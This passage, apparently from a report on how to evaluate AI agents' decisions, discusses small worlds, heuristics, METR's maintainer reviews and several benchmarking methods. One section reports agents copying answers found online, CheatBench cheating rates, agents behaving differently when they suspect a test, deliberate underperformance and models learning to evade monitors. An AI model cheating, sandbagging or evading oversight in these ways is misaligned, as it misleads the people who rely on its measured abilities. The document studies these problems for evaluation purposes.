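Savage's own theory raises the same problem. Taken to its extreme, it would require people to decide once, for the rest of their lives, what to do in every possible circumstance. Savage compared this to the proverb "Look before you leap" and called the extreme version "utterly ridiculous" because no one could carry it out. The opposing proverb is that you can cross a bridge when you come to it. In Savage's account, people do this by confining their attention to a "small world", a problem simple enough that they can look before they leap.

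Savage showed what a small world leaves out with the example of a man called Jones, who can buy a sedan or a convertible for $1,000, or keep the money. In the small world, these are three certain outcomes, but in the larger world each is a gamble, because its value to Jones depends on what happens later. The convertible is worth more to him if he gets the long holiday in a warm place that he hopes for, and he would not want either car if illness in the family left him short of money.

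This can distort probabilities even if the person's choices are perfectly consistent. Suppose Jones thinks that a warm summer has a probability of 0.5, and that winning a convertible would be worth $3,000 to him in a warm summer and $1,000 in a cold one. If he can bet on either kind of summer to win the car, he will bet on a warm one. An observer who assumes that the car is always worth the same will conclude that he thinks a warm summer is more likely. If *v* is the value of the prize and *B* is the event, Savage's formula for the probability that the observer would infer is

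$$Q(B) = \frac{P(B)\,E[v \mid B]}{E[v]} = \frac{0.5 \times 3000}{0.5 \times 3000 + 0.5 \times 1000} = 0.75$$

Savage showed that a small world can satisfy all his axioms and still give the wrong probabilities in this way. He thought people were unlikely to be misled by such a world, but he had no practical method of detecting one, which he considered "ground for caution". The problem does not arise when the event is unrelated to the value of the prize, as in an ordinary lottery.

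Giving each outcome a fixed value is a similar simplification. In *STOCKTAKE*, a unit of unmet demand always costs $20. A real importer might lose more by running out during a canal closure, if customers urgently need the goods and stop buying from it afterwards. An agent that held the right amount of stock for that importer would look too cautious in the test.

In *On the Foundations of Decision Theory* (2017), the economist Ken Binmore puts more weight on surprises. He points out that Savage's axioms require choices to be consistent but not accurate. On his reading, people can make their beliefs consistent only by considering in advance all the information they might receive. That is impossible if something can happen that they had not thought of, as in the financial crisis of 2007–2008. After such a surprise, updating the old probabilities is not enough, and they need a new list of possible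 states. Binmore takes Savage's phrase "utterly ridiculous" to describe using the theory outside small worlds, but Savage applied it to the more extreme idea of planning a whole life in detail.

The psychologist Gerd Gigerenzer applied the distinction to AI in *Psychological AI*. He defines a small world as one where all possible states and their consequences are known, and he divides small worlds into two kinds, depending on whether the probabilities are also known.

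| Situation | What the agent knows | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Risk | States, consequences and probabilities | The game with three boxes and stated odds |
| Ambiguity | States and consequences | A bandit problem with rewards of 0 or 1 |
| Uncertainty, or a large world | Only some of the states and consequences | Planning research on an untried material |

Tasks with a known best choice are small worlds by this definition, because computing the best choice requires knowing the states and consequences. According to *Cognitive Processes in Decisions Under Risk are not the Same*, Elkhonon Goldberg and Kenneth Podell made a similar complaint in 1999, objecting that experiments in cognitive neuroscience almost always had one correct response, regardless of who was choosing.

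A world can be "small" because all its possibilities are known or because someone can examine them all, and chess is small only in the first sense. Binmore counts games as small worlds almost by definition, and chess fits Gigerenzer's definition because the rules fix every possible position. Savage, however, used chess as an example of a problem too large for his principle, since nobody can examine every line of play. More computing power helps with the kind of size Savage had in mind, but it doesn't help a laboratory that has overlooked the most promising material.

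### When a simple rule does better

No simple rule can beat the optimal choice on average if the probabilities and values are right, but a choice that is optimal under a wrong model can do worse than a simple rule that doesn't use the model. According to *Free Energy Heuristics* (2026), Gigerenzer and his collaborators have spent three decades documenting simple rules that match or beat methods that use far more information. One of them, take-the-best, compares options on the most informative feature and moves to the next most informative one only if they tie.

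The shop that orders 100 or 200 units of stock shows how this can happen. Ordering 100 always earns $600, and ordering 200 is better only if the probability of high demand is above 0.4. Suppose the true probability is 0.2, but the shop has only four past periods from which to estimate it. An optimiser that trusts this estimate orders 200 whenever at least two of the four periods had high demand, which happens 18% of the time. Its average profit is

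$$0.82 \times 600 + 0.18 \times 400 \approx 564$$

A shop that always orders 100 earns $600, partly because it ignores four observations that contain little information, and partly because 100 happens to be the right amount to order. In a shop where high demand has a probability of 0.6, the same rule earns $600, while the optimiser earns about $764 on average. How good a method is therefore depends on where someone uses it. This is the central idea of ecological rationality, a view of rational choice that Gigerenzer helped to develop.

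One reply is that ignoring information helps less as data accumulate. With 20 past periods, the optimiser in the first shop would order the wrong amount only 1% of the time and lose $2 on average. *When Ignorance is Bliss* (2014) gives a more general result for certain prediction tasks. With small samples, ignoring the available information can be better than updating from a starting assumption chosen to favour no possibility. It concludes that with more data, updating does almost as well in the worst case and substantially better in most other cases.

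Another reply is that the optimiser above was poor. If it had accounted for the fact that most shops of this kind have low demand, it would have required more than two busy periods before ordering 200, and it would often have followed the simple rule. *Free Energy Heuristics* develops this reply mathematically. If an agent is sufficiently unsure how reliable its evidence is, the best policy is to stop after a limited number of clues, and under stronger conditions that policy makes the same choices as take-the-best. The simple rule is then optimal under a better model, but someone still has to know enough about the environment to choose that model or rule.

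Evaluators could test how well agents handle inaccurate probabilities by putting slightly wrong ones in the instructions and scoring choices against the true ones. An agent that calculates the best choice from the stated probabilities might then do worse than one that hedges against errors in them.

### Does the level of the score carry over?

Some of the best evidence comes from software development, because open-source projects have maintainers who decide whether to accept proposed code changes. METR, an organisation that measures what AI agents can do, compared automatic tests with human judgement in two studies.

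In METR's *Research Update* (2025), an agent based on Claude 3.7 Sonnet attempted 18 tasks from two large projects. Its code passed the original developers' tests 38% of the time (±19 percentage points). METR then reviewed 15 of the agent's proposals by hand and found that none could be accepted as it was, including four that had passed every test. METR estimated that a person would need an average of 26 minutes to fix each of those four, about a third of the time the original developers spent on a task.

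In that study, METR did the reviewing itself. For the follow-up, METR's *Many SWE-bench passing PRs would not be merged into main* (2026), four maintainers from three projects reviewed 296 changes by five models. The tasks came from SWE-bench Verified, a widely used benchmark that scores code with automatic tests. The maintainers did not know whether a person or a model had written each change. They also reviewed 47 human-written changes that the projects had already accepted, and approved only 68% of them. METR therefore divided the models' approval rates by 0.68, so an approval rate of 34% counts as 50%.

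Even after this adjustment, the models' scores were on average 24 percentage points lower when maintainers judged the code than when automatic tests did. The difference was about 18 points for one project and 23 for another, so users can't correct a benchmark score by subtracting a fixed amount. Much of the difference arises because the tests check whether code works, while maintainers also care whether other people can read it and whether it follows the project's standards.

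The agents had only one attempt, while human developers can usually revise their work after comments, so METR does not claim that the models cannot write acceptable code. The newest model in the study, Claude 4.5 Sonnet, is well behind today's leading models, and performance on realistic work has improved quickly since then. In the Remote Labor Index, a benchmark of freelance projects, the best agents' success rate rose from 2.5% to about a fifth in a year, according to IT Brew's *This AI safety org is tracking how each AI model ‘cheats’*.

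### Does the ranking carry over?

A user choosing between agents may only need a benchmark to rank them correctly. In METR's follow-up, large differences between models' test results carried over to maintainers' approval better than small ones. Claude 3.5 Sonnet passed the automatic tests on 30 of 95 tasks and Claude 3.7 Sonnet on 51, and the maintainers also approved far more of the newer model's changes. Claude 4 Opus passed on 60, but its approval rate was hardly higher than Claude 3.7 Sonnet's, because much of its improvement was code that worked but was not good enough to accept. GPT-5 passed on 61 but wrote code of substantially lower quality than the Anthropic models did. METR still considers benchmarks useful for comparing models.

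A good score on one test can also fail to carry over to another. In *Good Judgment, Bad Advice*, Vats (2026) studied controllers, programs or small models that advise an agent at certain moments, for example on whether to recheck its work before finishing. The agent, based on Claude Sonnet 5.5, worked on 21 computer tasks from the benchmark Terminal-Bench 2.1. One controller was Jev, a model built to choose between stated options. Another was a placebo that gave random advice in the same proportions as Jev had in earlier runs.

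Vats also measured the controllers' judgement separately from its effects, by showing them recorded moments from the runs that had no controller and comparing their answers with how those runs ended. The judgement score in the table is the chance that a controller rates a successful run as more likely to be finished than a failed one, with ties counting as half.

| Controller | Judgement score | Tasks passed | Cost per attempt |
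|---|---|---|---|
| None | – | 73.0% | $0.177 |
| Fixed rules | 0.62 | 73.0% | $0.191 |
| Claude Haiku 5.5 | 0.60 | 76.2% | $0.213 |
| Jev | 0.78 | 73.0% | $0.206 |
| Placebo | – | 71.4% | $0.156 |

Jev had the best judgement but raised the cost of a task by an average of 19% without raising the success rate. Its main fault was that it underestimated finished work, giving it on average a 50% chance of being complete when 87% of it was correct. It would have triggered another check in 29 of the 53 recorded runs, and 23 of those 29 were already correct. No controller ever recommended giving up, although abandoning hopeless tasks was the one action designed to save money.

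The ranking of the controllers partly carried over, since Jev cost less than Claude Haiku and about as much as the fixed rules. But the judgement test compared the controllers only with one another, and using no controller was cheaper. The evidence about success rates is much weaker than the evidence about cost, because with so few tasks, Jev's true effect on the success rate could be anything from a loss of 11 percentage points to a gain of 13.

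### Do agents fail in the same way?

If a test shows how agents go wrong, users know where to check the agents' work, even if the scores don't carry over. Nesta, a British research and innovation foundation, turned some of its own past analyses into tests for coding agents. In Nesta's *Three tips we learnt from benchmarking Claude as a quant analyst*, every run successfully combined messy administrative spreadsheets into one dataset. Nesta then used spreadsheets where the reporting and methodology had changed partway through the series, so the earlier and later figures were not comparable.

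| What the instruction said about the change | Runs that handled it correctly |
|---|---|
| Deal with changes as appropriate | 0% |
| A change took place in a particular year | About 20% |
| Exactly how the definition changed | 100% |

Nesta's agents could write code and make the adjustment, but they usually didn't work out what it should be. A test that described the change exactly would have given them a perfect score. In *AlgoWorlds*, GPT-5.6 Sol usually collected the facts it needed but then failed to find the best combination. Nesta's agents failed at an earlier stage, when they had to work out what the problem was, so a user who relied on *AlgoWorlds* to decide what to check would have checked the wrong stage.

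Nesta's agents also missed a problem in a difference-in-differences study. This method estimates a policy's effect by comparing changes in an affected group with changes in an unaffected one, and generally assumes that the two would have changed in parallel without the policy. Nesta's analysts had concluded that the data violated core assumptions of the model. The agents raised concerns in some runs but never reached that conclusion.

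Irrelevant details may influence agents' choices across many kinds of tasks. When Nesta asked for the average effects of survey features, the agents estimated effects for individuals if they worked in the programming language R and for the whole population if they worked in Python. Either can be valid, but the choice should depend on the research question. A product's position on the page similarly influenced the shopping agents in earlier experiments.

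These results come from Nesta's own account, which does not give the number of runs. Nesta first tested Claude Opus 4.6 and saw no change when it repeated the tests with Claude Fable 5, so the results are not limited to one model.

METR's first study also suggests that test results are a poor guide to faults the tests do not measure. Three of the four proposals that passed the tests had problems with formatting or similar standards, as did eight of the 11 that failed. Four proposals are too few to compare the two rates precisely.

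### Shortcuts and recognisable tests

An agent can score well without making the decision if it finds the answer somewhere. In several of METR's runs in 2025, the agent found the original developer's solution online, and METR excluded those runs. If an agent solves half of all tasks itself and finds the answers to half of the others, it scores 75%. A company using that agent to choose a supplier should expect 50%, because nobody has stored the answer to its problem.

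The nonprofit Center for AI Safety built CheatBench to measure how often models take shortcuts of this kind. IT Brew reports a cheating probability of 11% for Claude Opus 5.5, 39% for Muse Spark 1.3, 75% for Gemini and DeepSeek, and 78% for Grok. Because these rates differ so much, a test whose answers agents can find could rank a worse agent above a better one. Mantas Mazeika, who worked on CheatBench, said that instructions such as "Do your own work" sometimes help.

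An agent may also recognise that it is taking a test and behave differently. Artificial tasks contain many clues, such as a single job in one published *AlgoWorlds* task that costs 6,103,515,625, a figure no real dispatcher would expect to see. Suppose an agent succeeds 90% of the time when it suspects a test and 60% of the time otherwise. If it suspects a test in 80% of test tasks and 10% of real ones, it will succeed in 84% of test tasks but only 63% of real ones. Test scores could also be too low, if an agent deliberately did badly to hide what it can do.

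There is some evidence on both possibilities. METR's *Progress Report June-August 2025* (2025) describes using AI to review GPT-5's written reasoning. The review helped METR conclude that GPT-5 was unlikely to be underperforming on purpose, but it also found many cases of cheating. Mazeika told IT Brew that some models notice during training that a monitor is watching them and learn to evade it, because that is the most efficient way to earn a reward. He said this problem had been mainly theoretical until recently. Neither source measures how much such awareness changes scores on decision tasks. An evaluator could estimate this by giving agents the same decisions twice, once as an obvious exercise and once as ordinary company records.

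### Why researchers still use simplified tasks

It is harder to tell why an agent chose badly in a real task than in a controlled test, because several possible causes are usually present at once. If a purchasing agent chooses a bad supplier, the reason may be poor data, a vague instruction, a dishonest supplier or bad luck. In the ACES shopping experiments, the researchers assigned product positions at random, so they could tell that position affected the choice. This would be harder to tell from records of real purchases, because shops often put popular products at the top.

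Vats's study also used a placebo to test whether the interruptions themselves caused Jev's extra cost. The placebo interrupted the agent at the same kinds of moments and did not raise the cost, so Vats attributes the increase to Jev's choices.

METR's follow-up is also a simplified comparison. The maintainers reviewed the same code that the automatic tests scored, so differences in agent skill or task difficulty can't explain the gap between the two sets of results. But the review was somewhat less realistic because the maintainers looked at code for old problems, without the automatic checks they would normally have.

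Some findings from simplified tasks depend on fewer assumptions than others. Nova Micro chose the more expensive of two identical products, which is a mistake for any user who cares about money. By contrast, the share of an agent's delivery plans that are optimal is useful only to a company that has similar costs and limits and gives the agent similar tools.

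## Judging decisions when the best choice is unknown

A hospital or laboratory that uses an agent to plan its purchases or research usually can't compute the best plan, because nobody knows all the options or how likely each outcome is. An evaluator then has to compare the agent's choice with a substitute, such as the result of a simple rule or an expert's opinion. Any substitute can make the choice look better or worse than it is.

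### Limits that no plan can beat

Some problems are fully specified but too large to solve exactly. An evaluator can then drop some of the rules and solve the easier problem that remains, which mathematicians call a relaxation. Every plan that the original rules allow is still allowed, so the best result in the easier problem is at least as good as the unknown optimum. It is therefore an upper bound, *U*. If *V*(*a*) is the value of the agent's plan and *V*\* is the optimum, then

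$$V(a) \le V^{*} \le U \quad \Rightarrow \quad \frac{V^{*} - V(a)}{V^{*}} \le \frac{U - V(a)}{U}$$

Suppose a hospital has $10,000 to spend on machines that save staff time.

| Machine | Price | Hours saved per week |
|---|---|---|
| A | $6,000 | 60 |
| B | $5,000 | 50 |
| C | $4,000 | 32 |

In the easier version, the hospital can buy a fraction of a machine. No machine saves more than 10 hours per $1,000, so $10,000 cannot save more than 100 hours. If the agent buys A and C, it saves 92 hours. The evaluator then knows, without looking for the best plan, that the agent's plan saves at most 8% fewer hours than the best one.

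With only three machines, we can see that 92 hours is the best possible result, because A and B together cost $11,000. The agent has lost nothing, and the whole 8% comes from allowing fractions. If the agent had bought B and C instead, it would have saved 82 hours, and the bound would have allowed for a loss of up to 18% when the true loss was about 11%. A small gap proves that a plan is good, but a large gap may come partly or entirely from a loose bound. The evaluator can investigate a large gap by restoring some of the rules, which tightens the bound, or by searching for a better plan. Finding one proves that the agent lost at least the difference.

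The hindsight optimum is also a bound, obtained by dropping the limit on what the agent knows.

A bound holds only for the problem as written, so an agent could beat it by negotiating a lower price, as with the hospital's gloves. Bounds therefore work best for large planning problems with fixed rules, like those in *ORAgentBench*.

### Simple rules as a minimum standard

When no useful bound is available, an evaluator can run a simple rule in the same environment as a baseline. In *CEO-Bench* (2026), a business simulation lasting 500 days, a rule-based heuristic did better than nearly all the models, so those models missed a better strategy, even though nobody knows the best one. Ranking agents by money alone, as in the simulated vending machine business of *Vending-Bench*, shows which agent earned more but not whether any of them ran the business well.

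As with normalised scores, results depend heavily on the choice of reference. *Large Language Model Orchestration under Heterogeneous Preferences via Explicit Persona Inference* (Shi, Wang and colleagues, 2026) uses a simulator of a ride-hailing service with 8 vehicles and 40 passengers. Each driver follows hidden rules, such as refusing long trips, and the dispatcher sees only which offers the driver accepts. The score rises by 3 points for each ride served and falls by 2 for each refusal by a driver, 0.5 for each refusal by a passenger and 0.01 for each second of waiting. The table gives average scores over ten runs.

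| Dispatcher | Score |
|---|---|
| Random assignment | −33.94 |
| Nearest vehicle | 11.03 |
| Planner that knows nothing about the drivers | 11.11 |
| Planner that learns the drivers' rules from their responses | 27.61 |
| Planner that knows the drivers' rules | 38.92 |

The uninformed planner improved on random assignment by 45 points, but sending the nearest vehicle did just as well, so planning added almost nothing until the planner learned about the drivers. Each average has a standard error of roughly 10 points, but the comparisons are more reliable than this suggests because all the dispatchers faced the same requests.

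In a separate test, GPT-5.4 mini chose the assignments. The researchers raised the penalty for a driver's refusal to 5 points and changed the offers so that they conflicted more with the drivers' rules. At the highest level of conflict, the best method that relied on prompts alone scored −30.90. A dispatcher that offered no rides would have scored about zero, assuming no penalty for unserved passengers. The researchers designed this level as a stress test, so we can learn little from it about an ordinary day, but the result is a reason to include doing nothing as a baseline.

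A rule can also be too strong to be a fair minimum. In *RetailBench*, for example, the reference policy used hidden data and a restocking rule tuned in the same kind of environment. The evaluator can limit this problem by giving the agent and the rule the same information and fixing the rule before generating the test cases.

### Giving similar people different agents

An evaluator without a suitable rule can still find out which of two agents does better by assigning them at random to similar users. In Anthropic's *Project Deal*, stronger and weaker models represented different people in a market. The stronger models got better prices, and the people with weaker models did not notice their disadvantage.

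Random assignment matters because people who choose a stronger model might also have better things to sell. If chance decides who gets which model, the difference between the average prices is an estimate of the model's effect. With *n* sales in each group and a standard deviation *s* in prices, the estimate and its standard error are

$$\hat{\Delta} = \bar{p}_{\text{strong}} - \bar{p}_{\text{weak}}, \qquad SE \approx s\sqrt{\frac{2}{n}}$$

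Suppose that sellers with the stronger model get $3 more on average, and that prices have a standard deviation of $20. The evaluator would need about 340 sales in each group for the difference to be statistically significant at the usual 95% level. Selling the same items in two parallel markets, once with each model, would be more efficient. If the price differences for the same item have a standard deviation of $8, about 28 items are enough.

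The result of such a comparison is relative. Suppose a bicycle is worth $40 to its owner and $60 to a buyer. A seller's agent that gets $55 for it instead of $45 moves $10 from the buyer to the seller, but the two people together gain $20 in either case. If everyone switched to the stronger model, buyers would have better agents too, and much of the sellers' advantage would disappear. Both models may also have missed another buyer who would have paid $90.

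A satisfaction survey would not replace this comparison, because the owner who gets $45 for the bicycle and the buyer of the $19.99 moisturiser may both be satisfied without knowing that a better deal was available.

### Scoring an answer against a list of points

The result of a decision to fund a clinical trial may take years to appear, so *BioDecisionBench* scores the reasoning behind such decisions. Its 40 tasks are based on 26 cases of faulty reasoning in the life sciences. Elicit, which sells AI research tools, developed the benchmark with pharmaceutical researchers and executives. Three language models score the answers to each task using its rubric, a detailed list of what a good answer should contain.

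One task concerns the time of day at which cancer patients receive immunotherapy. Several observational studies found that patients treated earlier in the day lived longer, and researchers planned at least 13 randomised trials. The first had positive results, but the paper reporting them was later retracted. The agent has to advise a hospital network on whether to change its schedule or pay for a trial.

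The rubric for this case lists 31 risks and limitations. For example, patients who live near a hospital tend to get earlier appointments, and they may also live longer because they can reach care more easily. In one analysis, the effect disappeared when the cut-off for an "early" treatment moved from 3:48 p.m. to 3:18 p.m.

Elicit's own agent had the highest score, 76.6%. Claude Opus 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol scored between 66% and 69%, and three specialised science agents between 45% and 49%. Elicit's agent writes a draft, has another model criticise it using guidance on common reasoning errors, and then revises it. In preliminary tests without the criticism and revision, it did no better than the others. The guidance and the rubrics come from the same company and probably cover similar errors, so part of the lead may come from that overlap. Elicit could test this by giving Claude Opus 5 the same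 guidance and a chance to revise.

Claude Opus 5 was also one of the three judges, so it scored its own answers. Averaging its scores with those of judges from two other companies reduces the effect of any favouritism.

A high rubric score does not guarantee a good decision. One of the 31 points is that the answer should not recommend switching to early treatment. If all the points counted equally, an answer that covered the other 30 and then recommended the switch would still score about 97%.

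Because all 26 cases are failures, the benchmark can hardly distinguish a careful agent from one that finds serious faults in every proposal. If half of a company's proposals were sound, the second agent would argue against those too. To tell the two apart, the benchmark would need cases in which the objections turned out to be wrong. Its authors also knew that each case had gone badly, which can make a warning sign look more obvious than it was at the time.

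### Comparing decisions with expert labels

If decisions are short and frequent, experts can decide a sample of cases, and the evaluator can check how often an agent agrees with them. *Decision Quality Evaluation Framework at Pinterest* (Tian, Paine and colleagues, 2026) describes such a set for content moderation. Specialists decide which items break the site's policy on adult content, and the researchers compare the decisions of other people and models with theirs. The table shows differences from a single non-expert reviewer, in percentage points. The models tested are well behind today's leading ones.

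| Reviewer | Accuracy | Violations caught | Acceptable items wrongly flagged |
|---|---|---|---|
| Majority of three non-experts | +3.6 | +4.0 | −2.8 |
| GPT-5, prompt meant to limit wrong flags | −5.8 | −10.3 | −0.5 |
| GPT-5, balanced prompt | +0.9 | +13.5 | +16.5 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro, balanced prompt | −6.9 | +22.5 | +47.7 |

The single reviewer is a human baseline, and the first row shows how much a human baseline depends on who provides it. With the balanced prompt, GPT-5 is slightly more accurate than one non-expert but less accurate than three non-experts who vote on the answer.

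The accuracy column can also mislead because the specialists' set has roughly as many violations as acceptable items, whereas violations on the site are rare. Suppose that 1 item in 100 breaks the policy and that each reviewer's error rates stay the same. In 10,000 items, GPT-5 with the balanced prompt would catch about 14 more violations than the single reviewer, but it would wrongly flag about 1,630 more acceptable items. Its accuracy would be about 16 points lower than the reviewer's instead of 0.9 points higher. Whether catching 14 more violations justifies 1,630 more wrong flags depends on how much harm each kind of error does, which the labels don't record. Pinterest combines several systems in practice, so these figures don't describe what its users experience.

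Evaluators also check whether reviewers agree with one another. Agreement of 95% sounds high, but two reviewers who each flagged 5% of items at random would agree 90.5% of the time. Cohen's kappa, which Tian and colleagues use, corrects for this. If *p*ₒ is the observed agreement and *p*ₑ the agreement expected by chance, then

$$\kappa = \frac{p_o - p_e}{1 - p_e} = \frac{0.95 - 0.905}{1 - 0.905} \approx 0.47$$

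A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement, and 0 means agreement no better than chance. High agreement doesn't prove that the reviewers are right, because they may all misunderstand the policy in the same way.

The right answer for the same item can also change. When Pinterest revises a policy, the specialists relabel the old items, and the researchers score every reviewer against the new labels. A model's accuracy can therefore fall even if its decisions stay the same. The labels measure how well a decision follows the current policy, not whether the policy is good.

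Some labels resemble expert judgement but come from a program. In *Decision-Centric Research*, Zeng, Huang and colleagues (2026) used fixed rules to label 2,000 generated cases about research decisions, such as whether the evidence is sufficient or whether to abandon a line of work. They trained a small model on 750 of the cases and tested it on cases from a different field of research. It gave the labelled answer in 89.4% of the test cases. DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash, a general-purpose model without this training, did so in 36.4% of them. Random guessing would get about 30%.

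The small model may have learned the program's rules rather than how to make much better research decisions. In a check on an earlier version of the benchmark, an independent model answered 60 cases without seeing the labels. It matched the labels in 15 cases, or 25%, while random answers would have matched 23%. A capable reader should match them more often than that if the labels followed from the evidence in each case. The check was small and involved no scientists, so it would be worth asking several to answer a sample of the current cases.

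### Users with invented preferences

An expert's label is little help if the right answer depends on a particular user's preferences and the user can't fully explain them. *Let's Have a Conversation* (Drossman, Jacquillat and Martin, 2026) studies this problem with simulated users. The paper's agent helps people choose start times for ten schools in San Francisco. Each school can start at one of three times, so there are 59,049 possible schedules.

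The researchers created 436 users, played by a language model in roles such as parent, principal and transport coordinator. Each user has a hidden formula for the value of a schedule:

$$U = w_1 f_1 + w_2 f_2 + w_3 f_3$$

The weights add up to 1. The first term rates the start time of the user's own school as 0, 0.5 or 1. The second is 1 if the number of students starting at the busiest time is within the user's limit, and 0 otherwise. The third is 1 if the average change from current start times is within the user's limit for that change, and 0 otherwise. Because the researchers invented the preferences, as Li did for the shopping assistant, a program can compute the best schedule for each user.

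Suppose a parent's weights are 0.5 for their school's start time, 0.3 for meeting the limit on students and 0.2 for keeping changes to the current times small. A schedule that gives their school the middle start time and meets the limit, but changes the current times too much, is worth 0.5 × 0.5 + 0.3 = 0.55. If the best schedule for this parent is worth 0.8, the agent scores 0.55 / 0.8, or about 0.69.

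The users don't reveal their formulas. A parent might only mention that an early drop-off is hard for the family. The table gives the results for the most successful of four agent designs, using GPT-4.1.

| Exchange | Average score | Best schedule found |
|---|---|---|
| None (default schedule) | 0.56 | 8.3% |
| One message and one reply | 0.70 | 16.7% |
| One message that shares everything, and one reply | 0.75 | 26.3% |
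| Full conversation | 0.93 | 65.1% |

A one-message test would have greatly underestimated this agent. The agent changes the schedule only through a few fixed tools, such as one that sets a school's start time. A general chatbot without these tools or background information on the schools found the best schedule in 31.4% of conversations. With GPT-5, the chatbot's rate rose to 44.7%, while the specialised agent's stayed about the same, at 63.3%.

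In one conversation, an agent that wrote its own code suggested leaving some schools without a start time. The simulated principal agreed to continue, and the agent removed the requirement that one school have a start time. A real principal who could not read the code might have agreed too.

Drossman and colleagues describe users who discover their preferences as they talk, but each simulated user's formula is fixed before the conversation and included in the user's instructions. The agent therefore learns about preferences that don't change. A real parent might decide that an early start is acceptable after hearing how many extra buses a later one would require. No fixed formula would then give the right score for the whole conversation.

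The simulated users also have a tool that shows whether a schedule is the best possible one for them, and the conversation ends when they reach it. They reached it in 284 of the 436 conversations (65.1%). Real people have no such tool, so they may accept a worse schedule or keep searching after they have seen the best one. For some users, the tool also shows which of their goals a schedule fails to meet. Among users who expressed themselves vaguely, this raised the success rate from 44.0% to 69.7%. The overall success rate therefore depends heavily on how the researchers built the simulated users.

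The researchers chose simulation because a study with people would be expensive and hard to repeat. Simulation lets them test every agent on the same users, which makes the comparison between designs more convincing than the success rate. Their main results include no comparison with real people. Even a small study with parents and principals could show whether the same design performs best.

### The best of five attempts

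The school problem has a finite list of schedules, but nobody can list everything an agent might say in an open conversation. Shi and colleagues faced this problem when they tested their planner, which infers others' hidden preferences from their behaviour, in several environments. In a game with 125 possible combinations of choices, a program computed the value of every one. A program could also check every option in a haggling game with a fixed menu of actions, but the researchers needed two reference results for that game. The plan that maximises the total gain for buyer and seller may not be the best one for the seller, because a higher price moves money from buyer to seller without changing the total.

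For SOTOPIA-Hard, a set of role-played social situations with free conversation, the researchers used a sampled oracle. They told the agent the other character's hidden goals and preferences, ran five conversations, and kept the one that a language model scored highest. The table shows average scores for two of the four models.

| Model | Best method without hidden information | Hidden information, one attempt | Hidden information, best of five |
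|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 3.313 | 3.294 | 3.712 |
| GPT-5.4-nano | 3.000 | 2.920 | 3.467 |

The hidden information by itself did not raise the scores. The increase came from choosing the best of five attempts, and the judge that made the choice also supplied the reported score. Some of the increase may therefore be luck. If scores for the same situation follow a normal distribution with mean μ and standard deviation σ, the highest of five scores is on average

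$$E[\max] \approx \mu + 1.16\,\sigma$$

Even if all five conversations were equally good and only the judge's scores varied, with a standard deviation of 0.36, picking the highest-scored conversation would raise DeepSeek's average from 3.294 to 3.712. Some of the variation probably reflects real differences in quality. A second judge could help separate these differences from scoring errors by scoring the chosen conversations again. If their scores fell back to the average, the first judge's choices were mostly conversations it had overrated by chance.

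A sampled oracle isn't an upper limit either. With 20 attempts instead of five, the expected maximum would be about μ + 1.87σ, so the same agent would appear further from the "oracle".

The judge's scores for the open conversations also failed to reveal a serious software fault. In the original runs, the planner looked for the other character's messages in the wrong place, so it never updated its beliefs. It still ranked between second and fourth of five methods on every model, and the five average scores were within 0.12 of one another. The researchers found the fault by auditing the software, and repairing it did not give the planner an advantage. In the game with 125 combinations, where choices could be compared with an exact reference, the effect of switching off belief updates was obvious, as average regret rose from 0.015 to 0.675.

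### Choosing a method

The table compares what an evaluator needs for each method with what the result can establish.

| Method | What it needs | What it can establish | Main error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bound | Complete rules and an objective | The largest possible loss | A loose bound makes a good plan look poor |
| Simple rule | A measurable result and a rule fixed in advance | Whether the agent meets a minimum standard | A weak rule makes a poor agent look good |
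| Human baseline | People who do the same task | Whether the agent does as well as those people | The result depends on who they are |
| Randomised comparison | Many similar users and a measurable result | Which agent does better in that setting | Both agents may do badly, or one user's gain may be another's loss |
| Expert rubric | Experts to write it and judges to apply it | Whether an answer covers the points the experts chose | An answer can cover most points and still recommend the wrong choice |
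| Expert labels | Experts who decide a sample of cases | Agreement with the experts under the current policy | The sample may differ from real cases, or the experts may share a mistake |
| Simulated users | An invented objective for each user | Which agent serves those users better | Real people may behave differently or change their minds |
| Sampled oracle | Repeated attempts and a judge | That some attempts receive higher scores | The judge may select a lucky score |
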